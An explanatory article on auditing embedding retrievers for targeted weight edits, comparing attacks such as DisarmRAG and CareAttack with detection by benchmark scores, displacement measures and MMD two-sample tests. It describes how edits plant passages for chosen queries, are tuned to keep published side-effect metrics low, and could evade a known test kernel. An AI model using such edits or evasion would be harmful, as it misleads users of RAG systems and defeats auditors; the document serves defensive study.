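# Detecting surgical edits to embedding models through statistical comparison of behavior

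## Embedding models, targeted edits and what it means to detect one

An embedding model is a neural network that maps a text to a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, so that related texts get nearby vectors. Search systems use such a model as a retriever. They compare the vector of a query with the vectors of the passages in a collection and return the passages whose vectors are closest. Many chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model writes its answer from the passages the retriever returned.

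Anyone can download an open retriever, alter its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and publish the result. A targeted edit is meant to change the model's behavior on a few chosen inputs and nowhere else, for instance so that one question about customer support returns a page with a false address. To look for such an edit, an auditor can compare the suspect model with the trusted original, called the reference model. Tools for this include two-sample tests, which check whether two sets of observations come from the same distribution; maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures the distance between two distributions; and centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how closely the similarities between inputs in one model match those in the other. How well these tools detect an edit depends on how rare the affected inputs are and on what legitimate changes were also made to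 the model.

### How a retriever ranks passages

The method is older than neural search. In 1975, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, Salton and colleagues represented documents and queries as vectors of word weights and ranked the documents by the cosine of the angle between the vectors. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2020) set out a neural version. One encoder maps all the passages to vectors in advance, a second maps the question at search time, and the system returns the *k* passages whose vectors lie closest. Many current retrievers use a single network *f* for both. The score of a passage *d* for a query *q* is then

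$$s(q,d)=\cos\big(f(q),f(d)\big)=\frac{f(q)\cdot f(d)}{\|f(q)\|\,\|f(d)\|}.$$

If every vector has length 1, the denominator is 1 and the score is the dot product. *Probabilistic Relevance Decisions for Semantic Retrieval* (2026) uses the open retriever BGE-M3 in this way, with vectors of 1,024 numbers.

Google DeepMind's *EmbeddingGemma model card* gives an example query that asks which planet people call the Red Planet. Three of the card's passages describe Venus's likeness to Earth, Mars's reddish look and Jupiter's red spot. The model turns each text into 768 numbers, and the passages' cosine similarities to the query are 0.3011 for Venus, 0.6359 for Mars and 0.4930 for Jupiter. From these three, the retriever returns the Mars passage when *k* = 1 and adds the Jupiter passage when *k* = 2. A targeted edit aimed at this query would succeed if Jupiter ranked above Mars while other queries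 kept their old rankings.

The absolute size of a score means little. Google's *Generating Embeddings with EmbeddingGemma 2 and Sentence Transformers* reports a score of 0.6880 between a sentence about the weather in Tokyo and one about buying groceries, higher than the older model's score for the correct answer about Mars. An auditor therefore needs a reference model to compare a suspect retriever's scores with, because there is no universal standard for a good match.

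### What training and editing do to the weights

Most of a retriever's weights are in large matrices. *W* denotes one of these matrices in the reference model and *W* + Δ*W* the same matrix in the suspect model, where Δ*W* is the update.

Benign fine-tuning is further training for an honest purpose, such as adapting a model to a language or a field. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, and it changes nearly all of them, mostly by a tiny amount. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, trained two small language models on instructions, Wikipedia articles and program code, and found that at most about one weight in 100,000 kept its old value. The updates had a few strong directions and many weak ones. After instruction training, the strongest direction in the update to each of one model's matrices held on average 4.2% of that update's energy (its squared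 size), compared with 0.6% for random noise.

How many weights count as changed depends on how finely one measures. *TopoTuner* (2026) counts only weights that moved by more than one millionth, and found that full fine-tuning on mathematics problems changed between 15% and 31% of the weights in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. In a first round of Altaf's own runs, which stored the weights in a 16-bit format, rounding erased small updates and 77% to 98% of the weights never changed. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the matrices, changes the model even less. In the runs that *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes, it moved the weights about one-seventh as much as full fine-tuning did and left the input and output layers bit-for-bit identical. All of these measurements come from models that generate text. Retrievers contain the same kind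 of matrices and learn in much the same way, so they probably show a similar pattern.

Published edits of retrievers are narrower. Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *DisarmRAG*, describe the edit as a low-rank update,

$$\Delta W = UV^{\top},$$

where *U* and *V* are thin matrices with only a few columns. When an internal signal *h* reaches the edited matrix, the edit adds *U*(*V*ᵀ*h*) to the result. A signal at right angles to the columns of *V* passes through as before, and one with a small component along them changes only slightly. That is how a change to weights that every text passes through can still have its main effect on a handful of texts. The edit that Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict-Aware Retriever Editing for Knowledge Injection Attacks on LLM-Based RAG Systems*, studied affected about a tenth as many parameters as LoRA.

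A compact update doesn't prove that a model was given a targeted edit, though. Legitimate LoRA updates are low-rank by construction, and the most concentrated updates in Altaf's experiments came from untargeted training on Wikipedia text with the words in scrambled order.

### Why people use republished retrievers

Most users of an open retriever could download it from its maker, and many do. In *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*, Friedman found that the most downloaded model on Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models, was a small embedding model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, with 255.4 million downloads. But third parties offer things the original lacks.

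Some of them convert the file to another format. Hugging Face's *all-MiniLM-L6-v2* repository holds the same model in a format that runs in a web browser. Others quantize it, storing the weights with fewer bits so that the model fits on a smaller machine. Unsloth, a community account that publishes quantized builds, is the third-largest source of derivative models on the platform, according to a Hugging Face report that Constellation Research quoted.

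Copies also protect against loss. The publisher of latentdivergence's *mole-minilm-l6-fp16* keeps a byte-identical copy so that nobody can rename or delete the file a browser extension depends on.

Other versions work better in one field. In *ChEmbed*, Shiraee Kasmaee, Khodadad and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a public retriever on about 1.7 million pairs of chemistry questions and passages. Its mean reciprocal rank, a score that equals 1 when the right passage always comes first, rose from 0.781 to 0.882 on a chemistry benchmark.

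Hugging Face (2026) reports in *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* that independent developers' share of all downloads rose from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025, and that individuals and small groups mostly quantize, adapt and redistribute other people's base models. Sentence Transformers' *Pretrained Models* reports over 6,000 community models in addition to the project's own. In the collection studied in *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025), 42.8% of the models that served as a base for others were themselves fine-tuned from another model. An edit made early in a chain of derivatives may reach users through a later publisher who doesn't know about it. Dai and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both treat the unverified third-party copy as the realistic route for a hostile edit.

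### Changed, confined, hostile

People who ask whether someone has tampered with a model often treat three questions as one: whether the model has changed, whether the change affects only a few inputs, and whether it was hostile. These questions can have any combination of answers.

A cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint of a file) shows whether a model is identical to the original. xberg's mirror, *Embedding Models*, publishes unmodified weights and checks every file against its hash at download. A quantized or fine-tuned copy is expected to have a different hash, so the check only confirms a change that the publisher has already announced.

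Determining whether the change is confined requires comparing behavior across many inputs. Honest training can also produce a local change. Dai and colleagues find that naive fine-tuning shifts a retriever's vectors globally, but *Less is More* (2025) found a more local effect when the language model RoBERTa was fine-tuned on a set of dialogues. The paper measured the local dimension of the vectors, roughly the number of directions in which they vary around a given point, before and after fine-tuning. The dimension fell markedly on dialogues from the same collection and stayed almost the same on text from Wikipedia and Reddit. This is only one geometric measure, and the vectors may have moved in ways that it misses.

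Embedding vectors can't show whether a change was hostile, because that depends on the editor's purpose. Suppose a hospital edits its retriever so that five queries about a drug return the new dosage guideline instead of the old one. This change is narrow, deliberate and helpful. Liu and colleagues mention a less clear case, in which an online shop alters the retriever in its own system to promote particular items. To judge such cases, an auditor has to check which passages rose in the rankings, who benefits and whether the publisher disclosed the change. A statistical comparison can at best identify which queries to examine.

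### Three kinds of access

What an auditor can establish depends on what is at hand.

An auditor who has only the suspect model can embed texts and look for odd neighbors, such as a passage that ranks first for an unrelated query. Without a baseline, ordinary retrieval mistakes look much like planted ones, and the auditor cannot tell whether anything changed.

With the outputs of both models, the auditor can feed the same text to each and compare the two vectors. This is the situation of someone who can reach the original only through a paid interface. Such a text is a probe, written *x*. Let *f* be the reference model and *g* the suspect model, with all vectors scaled to length 1. The displacement of the probe is the distance between its two vectors:

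$$\delta(x)=\|g(x)-f(x)\|.$$

Displacement runs from 0, for identical vectors, to 2, for opposite ones. It is meaningful only if *g* was derived from *f*, because separately trained retrievers place their vectors along unrelated axes. Their rankings also differ widely. Wang and Tallent (2025), in *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems*, compared three popular models and found that each pair shared only 43% to 54% of their top 50 passages.

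With the weights of both models, the auditor can do all of this and also subtract one set of weights from the other to get Δ*W*. The subtraction requires the right original, and even official releases can be misleading about which model that is. Altaf found that one released version of the language model OLMo 2 1B had a cosine of 0.00 with the main release of its supposed base model, as if the two were unrelated. The same version had a cosine of 0.995 with a checkpoint from a different branch of the project.

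### Numerical noise and the hard null hypothesis

Two runs of the same unedited retriever should produce the same vectors, and they nearly always do. Wang and Tallent embedded the same texts five times with each of three models, in four number formats and with the software's determinism settings on and off. The distance between runs was exactly zero in every configuration. Switching from the 32-bit format to a 16-bit one moved the vectors by 0.0006 for FP16 and 0.0063 for BF16. Shared servers are another source of noise. Computers round at each step of a long sum, so the order of the additions affects the last digits, and *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that this order can depend on which other requests the server handles in the same batch. An auditor can remove nearly all of this variation by running both models on one machine, in one format and with the same batches.

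The remaining noise is small beside the effect of a successful edit. The score of a query and a passage can change by at most δ(*q*) + δ(*d*), because

$$g(q)\cdot g(d)-f(q)\cdot f(d)=\big(g(q)-f(q)\big)\cdot g(d)+f(q)\cdot\big(g(d)-f(d)\big)$$

and a dot product with a vector of length 1 never exceeds the length of the other vector. In the planet example Mars leads Jupiter by 0.1429. To close that gap the query and the two passages must move so that 2δ(*q*) + δ(Mars) + δ(Jupiter) is at least 0.1429, which means that at least one of the three texts has a displacement of 0.036 or more. That is over five times the BF16 drift, though Wang and Tallent measured the drift on a different model. Near-ties are another matter. The model card's fourth passage, on Saturn, scored 0.4889, only 0.0041 below Jupiter, and rounding alone could swap those two. A changed ranking is weaker evidence than a large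 displacement.

Statisticians frame a detection problem with a null hypothesis, a description of the ordinary case that they assume is true until the data make it implausible. The auditor reduces the comparisons to one number and raises an alarm if that number passes a threshold. The false-alarm rate, α, is the probability of an alarm when the null hypothesis is true. Power is the probability of an alarm when the model has been edited. Lowering the threshold raises both, so power can be interpreted only alongside the false-alarm rate. An auditor who screened 6,000 unedited community models at α = 0.05 would still get about 300 alarms.

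One possible null hypothesis is that the suspect model equals the reference model apart from numerical noise. This is easy to test when the original is available. Every text passes through the edited matrix, so most probe embeddings shift at least slightly, and a handful of probes run under matched conditions will usually expose the difference. If the auditor has both files, comparing hashes is even quicker. But these tests would also flag ChEmbed and Google DeepMind's own 4-bit version of EmbeddingGemma, which scores 60.62 on a multilingual benchmark against 61.15 for the full model. Altaf makes a similar point about weights, arguing that any difference between two trained matrices stands out from random noise, so the informative comparison is with other models that had matched training.

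The hard null hypothesis is that the suspect model has changed only by benign fine-tuning. It covers every model that an honest dataset and training recipe could produce, and the auditor has to set a threshold that few of these models cross. Some of them look suspicious. ChEmbed, for example, adds 900 chemical terms to unused slots in its base model's vocabulary, so texts containing those terms are tokenized differently and their embeddings may change much more than those of other texts. An auditor who calibrated the threshold on fine-tunes that leave the vocabulary unchanged could mistake this for a targeted edit.

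Three more quantities complete the notation. The probe distribution, *P*, is the source from which the auditor draws probes, such as a log of real queries or a sample of web text. The probe budget, *n*, is the number of probes. Edit sparsity, ε, is the share of *P* that the edit changes:

$$\varepsilon=\Pr_{x\sim P}\big[\text{the edit displaces } x \text{ by more than } \tau\big],$$

where τ is a displacement too small to matter, and the comparison is with the same model without the edit. On average *n*ε of the probes fall on affected inputs. The auditor does not know ε and has to reason about a range of values. Nor is ε a property of the edit alone. An edit that touches one in 100,000 general web queries might touch one in 100 of the questions that customers put to a single company, and an auditor who draws probes from those questions faces a problem a thousand times less sparse.

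## How much a targeted edit changes

An auditor who does not know which queries an editor chose will rarely test one of them by chance, so the auditor must usually rely on the edit's side effects, the changes it causes on all other texts. Most of the evidence on side effects comes from researchers who build such edits and measure the side effects to show that an edit would go unnoticed. They usually report scores on retrieval benchmarks. A retrieval benchmark is a fixed set of queries, each with a list of relevant passages, and the score averages how well the model ranks those passages.

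### One edited query

Dai and colleagues built DisarmRAG, an edit that makes a retriever return a planted passage for a chosen question. The passage instructs the chatbot to rely only on the retrieved text. They tested the method on Contriever, an open retriever from 2022, using a separate edit for each question. The planted passage reached the top five results for all 100 test questions from each of three datasets.

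Dai and colleagues then ran the edited retriever on BEIR, a public collection of retrieval benchmarks. The table gives the change in percentage points for two of their four measures. Recall@100 is the share of relevant passages that appear in the first 100 results, and MRR is the mean reciprocal rank.

| Dataset | Measure | Unedited | 1 query | 5 | 10 | 20 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
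| Natural Questions | Recall@100 | 77.32 | −1.13 | −1.36 | −1.44 | −3.42 | −3.61 |
| Natural Questions | MRR | 23.06 | −0.09 | −0.12 | −0.36 | −1.57 | −1.65 |
| HotpotQA | Recall@100 | 70.64 | −0.39 | −0.92 | −1.79 | −2.82 | −3.25 |
| HotpotQA | MRR | 64.01 | −0.32 | −1.15 | −3.61 | −4.35 | −5.15 |
| MS MARCO | Recall@100 | 67.12 | −0.12 | −1.17 | −1.62 | −3.07 | −3.40 |
| MS MARCO | MRR | 17.13 | −0.13 | −0.24 | −0.50 | −1.41 | −1.65 |

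With one edited query, eleven of the twelve scores fell by less than 0.4 points and the twelfth by 1.13. Dai and colleagues conclude that the edited model is indistinguishable from the original on ordinary tasks, with differences of at most 1%.

In the full results, MRR moved by more than a point on four of the 13 BEIR datasets. It fell by 2.0 on FEVER, a set of factual claims to check, by 1.6 on NFCorpus and by 1.3 on SciFact, and it rose by 2.8 on TREC-COVID. TREC-COVID has only 50 queries, compared with thousands for FEVER, so chance changes on a few queries could have produced the rise.

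The FEVER result also implies a minimum number of affected queries. A query's reciprocal rank lies between 0 and 1, so no single query can lower the total by more than 1. For the mean to fall by 0.020, the ranking must have changed for at least about 2% of FEVER's queries, although the editor had targeted just one. Because the edit affected more than its target, the edit sparsity ε depends heavily on the threshold τ. ε is tiny if τ is high enough to exclude everything but the target, but it may be close to 1 if τ is barely above numerical noise, since the edit shifts most texts at least slightly.

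### More targets and other models

All twelve scores fell further each time the number of edited queries increased, from one up to 25. The loss in MRR grew sixteenfold on HotpotQA, while the loss in recall on Natural Questions only tripled. By the argument used for FEVER, the 25-query edit must have changed the ranking for at least 5% of HotpotQA's queries. The planted passages still reached the top five for 95% to 100% of the targets.

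These losses can look smaller than they are when given in percentage points. On MS MARCO, the 25-query edit lowered NDCG, a score that gives more credit to relevant passages near the top, by 2.62 points. The unedited model scored 26.93, so the edit reduced its score by almost a tenth.

The choice of retriever mattered as much as the number of targets. On Natural Questions, an edit lowered Recall@100 by 0.29 points for SimCSE, a sentence-embedding model from 2021, and by 3.54 points for GTE, a retriever from 2023. GTE's drop was nearly as large as Contriever's after 25 queries were edited. GTE found 86.95% of the relevant passages before the edit and SimCSE only 34.73%, but GTE also lost a larger share of its starting recall, 4.1% against 0.8%. Dai and colleagues do not explain the difference, and three models are too few to show what makes a retriever easy to edit without losing recall.

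Training the model directly toward the same goal is a cruder method and does far more damage. When Dai and colleagues did this to Contriever, its recall fell by 77.1 points from 93.6 on FEVER and by 69.5 points from 70.6 on HotpotQA, where it then found almost nothing. (The paper calls these changes relative, but its other tables show that they are percentage points.) Any benchmark would reveal damage this large.

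### One hundred targets at once

Liu and colleagues edited two newer retrievers, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B and BGE-M3. Their edit, CareAttack, brings five chosen passages into the top five results for each of 100 target prompts, out of collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million passages. With the passages in the MS MARCO collection, a chatbot built on Mistral-7B gave the planted false answer to 47% of the target prompts before the edit to Qwen3 and 93% after it.

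For comparison, Liu and colleagues pursued the same goal with LoRA fine-tuning and MEMIT, an earlier method for rewriting many facts in a language model at once. The table shows the average number of the five chosen passages that reached the top five before and after CareAttack, and how much each method changed results on other prompts.

| Retriever | Dataset | Chosen passages in top 5 | Non-target change: CareAttack | MEMIT | LoRA |
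|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | HotpotQA | 4.72 → 5.00 | 0.0024 | 0.0025 | 0.0340 |
| Qwen3 | MS MARCO | 1.87 → 4.84 | 0.0209 | 0.0383 | 0.1505 |
| Qwen3 | Natural Questions | 2.65 → 4.93 | 0.0024 | 0.0824 | 0.0631 |
| BGE-M3 | HotpotQA | 4.87 → 4.99 | 0.0059 | 0.0060 | 0.0782 |
| BGE-M3 | MS MARCO | 2.41 → 4.89 | 0.0170 | 0.0093 | 0.4273 |
| BGE-M3 | Natural Questions | 3.18 → 4.90 | 0.0201 | 0.0077 | 0.4437 |

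On HotpotQA, the unedited retrievers already returned nearly all the chosen passages, so the edit needed to change little and its side effects were small. In all six cases, LoRA disturbed other prompts at least seven times as much as CareAttack did.

CareAttack had much smaller side effects than MEMIT on Qwen3 with Natural Questions. On BGE-M3, however, MEMIT disturbed other prompts about half as much as CareAttack did on both MS MARCO and Natural Questions, and it was nearly as effective, with 4.80 and 4.87 chosen passages in the top five. The size of the side effects depends on the combination of method and model, so an auditor can't assume that side effects measured on one retriever will be the same size on another.

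### What the averages leave out

The non-target column needs careful reading. For each non-target prompt *q*, let *h*(*q*) be the number of its ground-truth passages, those the dataset marks as relevant, in the top five. Over *m* such prompts, the metric is

$$\Delta\mathrm{NT@5}=\left|\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}h_g(q_i)-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}h_f(q_i)\right|,$$

where *f* is the reference model and *g* the edited one. The absolute value comes after the averaging, so opposite changes cancel. Suppose that among 1,000 prompts 50 lose a relevant passage and 50 others gain one. The metric is then exactly 0, although the edit changed the results of one prompt in ten. Averaging |*h_g*(*q*) − *h_f*(*q*)| over the prompts would give 0.1.

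A small value can also reflect many changes. Liu and colleagues do not state *m*, the number of prompts, but a minimum can be worked out from their results. Each passage gained or lost changes the average by 1/*m*. They also tested PoisonedRAG, an attack that plants specially worded passages without changing the retriever, and one version of it scored 0.0001 on MS MARCO with Qwen3. The unrounded score must be below 0.00015, so there must have been more than 6,600 prompts. If CareAttack's 0.0209 comes from the same prompts, it is a net change of at least about 140 relevant passages.

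At low values, the metric cannot distinguish an edited retriever from an unedited one. PoisonedRAG reached 0.0039 on Natural Questions without changing any weights, higher than CareAttack's 0.0024 on the same retriever and dataset.

The metric counts relevant passages in the top five, so it doesn't change when a relevant passage drops from first place to fifth or when one irrelevant passage replaces another. This is a major limitation on Natural Questions, where Qwen3 originally found an average of 0.28 relevant passages in the top five for the 100 target prompts, so at least 72 of those prompts had none. If the non-target prompts are similar, the edit could change all five results for most of them without affecting the metric, as long as no relevant passage entered the top five.

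Vectors can also move without changing the ranking. In the planet example, the query and both passages could each move by 0.035 and Mars would still come first. A benchmark would record no change, but comparing the vectors directly would show three displacements well above rounding noise.

Neither Dai and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues report how far edits move the embeddings of ordinary texts. The closest evidence is Dai and colleagues' brief check of a reranker, a model that reads a query and a passage together and scores the match. Edits raised the average score of 50 target pairs from 0.000 to 0.999 and changed the scores of other pairs by less than 0.005 on average. But a reranker produces no separate vectors to compare, and the small average change could come from small changes to all the other pairs or large changes to a few.

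An editor can also tune an edit until a published metric looks good. Liu and colleagues added a correction stage to CareAttack and aligned it with their non-target metric. On Qwen3 with Natural Questions, the correction reduced that metric from 0.0747 to 0.0024, while the number of chosen passages in the top five fell only from 5.00 to 4.93. It is unknown whether the vectors of ordinary texts also moved back toward their old positions. On BGE-M3 with MS MARCO, the correction changed neither number.

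### An earlier case from face recognition

Targeted edits to embedding models appeared in face recognition before they appeared in text retrieval. A face-recognition network maps each photograph to a vector, and two photographs are classified as the same person if their vectors are close enough. *Facial Misrecognition Systems* (Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir, 2023) showed that a linear change to the last layer of one such network, FaceNet, could cause errors only on chosen people. One version of the edit causes photographs of the same person to be classified as different people, and another causes photographs of two different people to be classified as the same person.

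After an edit to hide one person, the network failed to match 97.4% of that person's pairs of photographs. Its accuracy on a standard benchmark of 6,000 pairs fell from 99.35% to 99.32%, a difference of about two pairs. Accuracy was 98.87% with ten people hidden and 98.98% with four pairs of people merged. One network's accuracy rose slightly after an edit, from 98.30% to 98.33%. In their main experiments, Zehavi and colleagues did not edit anyone who appeared in the benchmark, so the score could only reflect side effects.

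Some geometry suggests that the vectors moved much more than the accuracy did. FaceNet's vectors have 512 numbers, and hiding one person flattens a single direction in that space. The squares of the 512 components of a vector of length 1 add up to 1, so on average 1/512 of the total lies along any given direction. If face vectors point in all directions equally often, losing that component displaces a typical vector by about

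$$\sqrt{1/512}\approx 0.044.$$

This estimated displacement is about seven times the drift that BF16 rounding causes in text retrievers. Hiding ten people would give a displacement of about √(10/512), or 0.14. Such displacements barely change the benchmark score because most of the benchmark's pairs are far from the threshold between "same" and "different". On a harder benchmark of people who look alike, where more pairs lie near the threshold, hiding one person lowered the score by 0.16 points, compared with 0.03 on the easier benchmark.

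Khan, Smith and Kulkarni (2026), in *WIP*, made more of the same edits. Merging 40 pairs of people reduced FaceNet's accuracy from 99.8% to 89.8%, while hiding 40 people reduced it by about 3 points at most. As with retrievers, editing more targets did more damage, and the amount depended on the kind of edit.

Khan and colleagues also report a detection test, which needs no clean copy of the model. It relies on the fact that these edits alter only the last layer. For each pair of photographs, the test measures the distance between them at the last layer and at a deep layer before it. It then converts each distance *d* into a score,

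$$R=\frac{p_{\text{different}}(d)}{p_{\text{same}}(d)+p_{\text{different}}(d)},$$

where the two densities are bell curves fitted to 64 ordinary pairs of each kind. A score near 1 means that the layer's output fits two different people. If the two layers' scores differ by more than a threshold, the test flags the pair. On 1,000 edited models for each kind of edit, and with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it flagged 95.6% of merged pairs and 92.0% of hidden ones.

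These results are strong, but the test only checks pairs of photographs that someone has already presented. An auditor would also need to find the people affected, which the test does not do. If one pair in 100,000 were affected, only about one alarm in 100 would be correct at that false-alarm rate. Khan and colleagues also note that the test may fail if an editor alters the earlier layers. CareAttack changes matrices inside the network, so the test would not apply to it directly.

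### Benchmark scores as a detector

Benchmarks catch crude edits, and few people would use a retriever that had lost most of its recall anyway. They are weak at detecting careful edits, partly because the targets barely affect the average score. In a benchmark of 5,000 queries, a single target can change the average by at most 0.02 points, even if the auditor happens to include it. Any further change has to come from the edit's side effects.

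Side effects of that size are also common in models that nobody has tampered with. Google DeepMind's 4-bit version of EmbeddingGemma scores 0.53 points below the full model. Editing one query caused a smaller drop in eleven of the twelve comparisons on Contriever. The comparison is rough because the models and benchmarks differ, but a threshold low enough to catch the edit would probably also flag many quantized copies.

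The pattern of gains and losses is not a much better guide. Dai and colleagues tested an older attack, TrojanRAG, which trains a retriever to return chosen passages when a query contains a trigger phrase. After training on Natural Questions, the retriever's MRR rose by 8.64 points on that dataset and fell by 6.75 on HotpotQA. Such shifts do make the model distinguishable from a clean reference, as they argue, but a retriever honestly adapted to one field could show the same pattern, and a buyer would take the gain as proof that the adaptation had worked.

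Small sets of reference inputs give even less assurance. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), an edited language model chose the same most likely next token as the original at every position tested in eight fixed prompts. According to the paper, this does not demonstrate identical behavior on all ordinary inputs. Even if the eight prompts had been a random sample, full agreement on them would show only, at 95% confidence, that the models differ on at most 31% of prompts.

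An auditor can get more information from the same benchmark by keeping the vectors. Scoring both models already requires embedding every query and passage with each, so measuring the displacement of every text takes almost no extra computation. This gives the auditor thousands of separate measurements instead of one average, including movements too small to change a ranking.

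## The case for two-sample tests

A two-sample test can show whether the stored vectors from two models differ by more than chance would explain. The auditor doesn't have to guess which queries an editor chose or which matrix the edit changed, because a suitable test detects any difference between two distributions if the samples are large enough. The auditor also sets the false-alarm rate in advance, and that rate holds even with few probes. Because the test uses only outputs, it works on any architecture and on models behind a paid interface. The face-recognition test, by contrast, relied on knowing that the edit was in the last layer.

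### Maximum mean discrepancy

Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, set out the test that most later work uses. Let *A* be the distribution of the reference model's vectors and *B* the distribution of the suspect model's. If *A* and *B* are the same, then any function of the vectors has the same average under both. MMD is the largest gap between the two averages that any function φ in a chosen set Φ of smooth functions can produce:

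$$\mathrm{MMD}(A,B)=\sup_{\varphi\in\Phi}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{u\sim A}[\varphi(u)]-\mathbb{E}_{v\sim B}[\varphi(v)]\Big).$$

Nobody has to search through the functions. For the sets that Gretton and colleagues use, the squared MMD reduces to three averages of a kernel *k*, a function that scores how similar two vectors are:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(A,B)=\mathbb{E}[k(u,u')]+\mathbb{E}[k(v,v')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(u,v)].$$

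Here *u* and *u*′ are independent draws from *A*, and *v* and *v*′ are independent draws from *B*. The first two terms measure the similarity of vectors from the same model, and the third measures similarity across the models. When *A* and *B* are the same, the terms cancel.

The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel,

$$k(u,v)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|u-v\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

which equals 1 for identical vectors and falls toward 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth σ sets how quickly it falls. For vectors of length 1, ‖*u* − *v*‖² equals 2 − 2cos(*u*, *v*), so the kernel depends only on the cosine that the retriever already uses for ranking. With a Gaussian kernel, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Simpler kernels lack this property. If *k* is the plain dot product, for example, MMD compares only the two average vectors, and an edit that moved two equally common texts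 by the same amount in opposite directions would leave it at zero.

In practice the auditor has *n* vectors from each model and estimates MMD² by

$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\big[k(u_i,u_j)+k(v_i,v_j)\big]-\frac{2}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}k(u_i,v_j).$$

The first sum leaves out the comparison of each vector with itself, which always gives 1 and would push the estimate up. The estimate is therefore unbiased, or right on average, but it can be slightly negative for a particular sample.

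### A worked example and the permutation test

Suppose that each vector is a single number. The reference model gives 0, 0, 1 and 1 for four probes, and the suspect model gives 2, 2, 3 and 3 for four other probes. With σ = 1, the kernel is 1 at distance 0, 0.607 at distance 1, 0.135 at distance 2 and 0.011 at distance 3. The average similarity is 0.738 within each model and 0.222 across the two, so

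$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2=0.738+0.738-2(0.222)\approx 1.03.$$

To judge whether 1.03 is large, the auditor pools the eight numbers and recomputes the statistic for each of the 70 ways to divide them into two groups of four. The division into 0, 0, 2, 2 and 1, 1, 3, 3 gives −0.07, for example. Only the original division and its mirror image reach 1.03. If the two models had the same distribution, the probability of a result this large would be 2/70, or about 0.029. This is the p-value, and because it is below a false-alarm rate of 0.05, the auditor would raise an alarm at that rate.

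This procedure is a permutation test. Larger samples have too many possible divisions to list, so the auditor tries a random selection. Under the rule in *MMD Two-sample Testing in the Presence of Arbitrarily Missing Data* (2024), the auditor pools the observed value with the values from *B* random permutations and raises an alarm if the observed value exceeds the ⌈α(*B* + 1)⌉-th largest in the pool. With 999 permutations and α = 0.05, the threshold is the 50th largest of 1,000 values.

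*A Kernel Two-Sample Test Invariant under Group Action* (2026) explains why the false-alarm rate holds at any sample size. When both sets of vectors come from the same distribution, every ordering of the pooled sample is equally likely, so the observed value is no more likely to rank near the top than one computed after shuffling. This is true whatever the shape of the distribution. Gretton and colleagues also derived a threshold that needs no shuffling, but it is very conservative. With four probes per model, it requires an MMD of 2.44, and with a Gaussian kernel MMD can never exceed 1.41.

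The guarantee covers only the null hypothesis that the two distributions are equal, so an auditor who wants to permit honest fine-tuning needs a test that tolerates some difference between them.

There is no similar guarantee for power. Gretton and colleagues prove this with a simple construction. In it, each draw from *B* is a random choice from the same 10,000 values, which were themselves drawn from *A*. The two distributions are different, but a sample of 100 from *B* has a 61% chance of containing no repeats, in which case it is indistinguishable from a sample of 100 from *A*, so no test can reliably tell the distributions apart with samples of that size.

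### Choosing the bandwidth

The bandwidth σ determines which differences the test is sensitive to. If σ is very small, each vector counts as similar only to itself, and the estimate is mostly noise. If σ is very large, all vectors look alike, and the test measures little beyond the difference between the two averages. A common default is the median heuristic, which *Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs* (2015) defines as the median distance between all pairs of points. In the worked example, this gives exactly 1. *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (2024) compared the heuristic with five fixed bandwidths from 0.1 to 10 on simulated data. The heuristic was about as powerful as the best fixed value, and sometimes more so, while 0.1 and 10 did noticeably worse.

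The default may be far too coarse for a targeted edit, though. If unrelated texts typically have a cosine of 0.3, the median distance between them is about 1.18. A text displaced by 0.036, which was enough to matter in the planet example, then has a kernel similarity of 0.9995 to its old position.

Schrab (2025), in *A Practical Introduction to Kernel Discrepancies*, stresses that the choice of kernel is important and describes estimators that adapt to the data. *MMD Aggregated Two-Sample Test* combines several kernels in one test, which controls false alarms even with small samples and doesn't require setting data aside to choose a kernel.

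Using several bandwidths also makes a test harder to evade. In *MMD-B-Fair*, Deka and Sutherland (2023) trained a network so that an MMD test could not distinguish its vectors for two groups of people. They used a range of bandwidths because a network trained against a single one could hide the difference at another scale. Someone who knew an auditor's kernel could exploit the same weakness.

### Model Equality Testing

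The best-known use of MMD for auditing AI models is checking language models that companies serve over the internet. A provider can quantize or fine-tune such a model, or watermark its output, without telling customers. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) tests whether a provider's answers come from the same distribution as answers from the official weights.

Gao and colleagues use a kernel that compares two answers only if they respond to the same prompt, and counts the positions where both have the same token (a word or piece of a word). This kernel can miss some differences even with unlimited data. They also tried two kernels that can in theory detect any difference, but these needed far more samples. One of them counts only identical answers, and a small sample may contain none.

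In the main experiments, each of 25 prompts was a 100-character string from Wikipedia in one of five languages, and the models continued it for up to 50 tokens. The test used an average of 10 answers per prompt from each model and a false-alarm rate of 5%. Its median power against quantization and watermarking was 77.4%. Power varied widely between models, as four of the eight that Gao and colleagues tested show:

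| Model | Watermark | 4-bit copy | 8-bit copy | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.05 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.43 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

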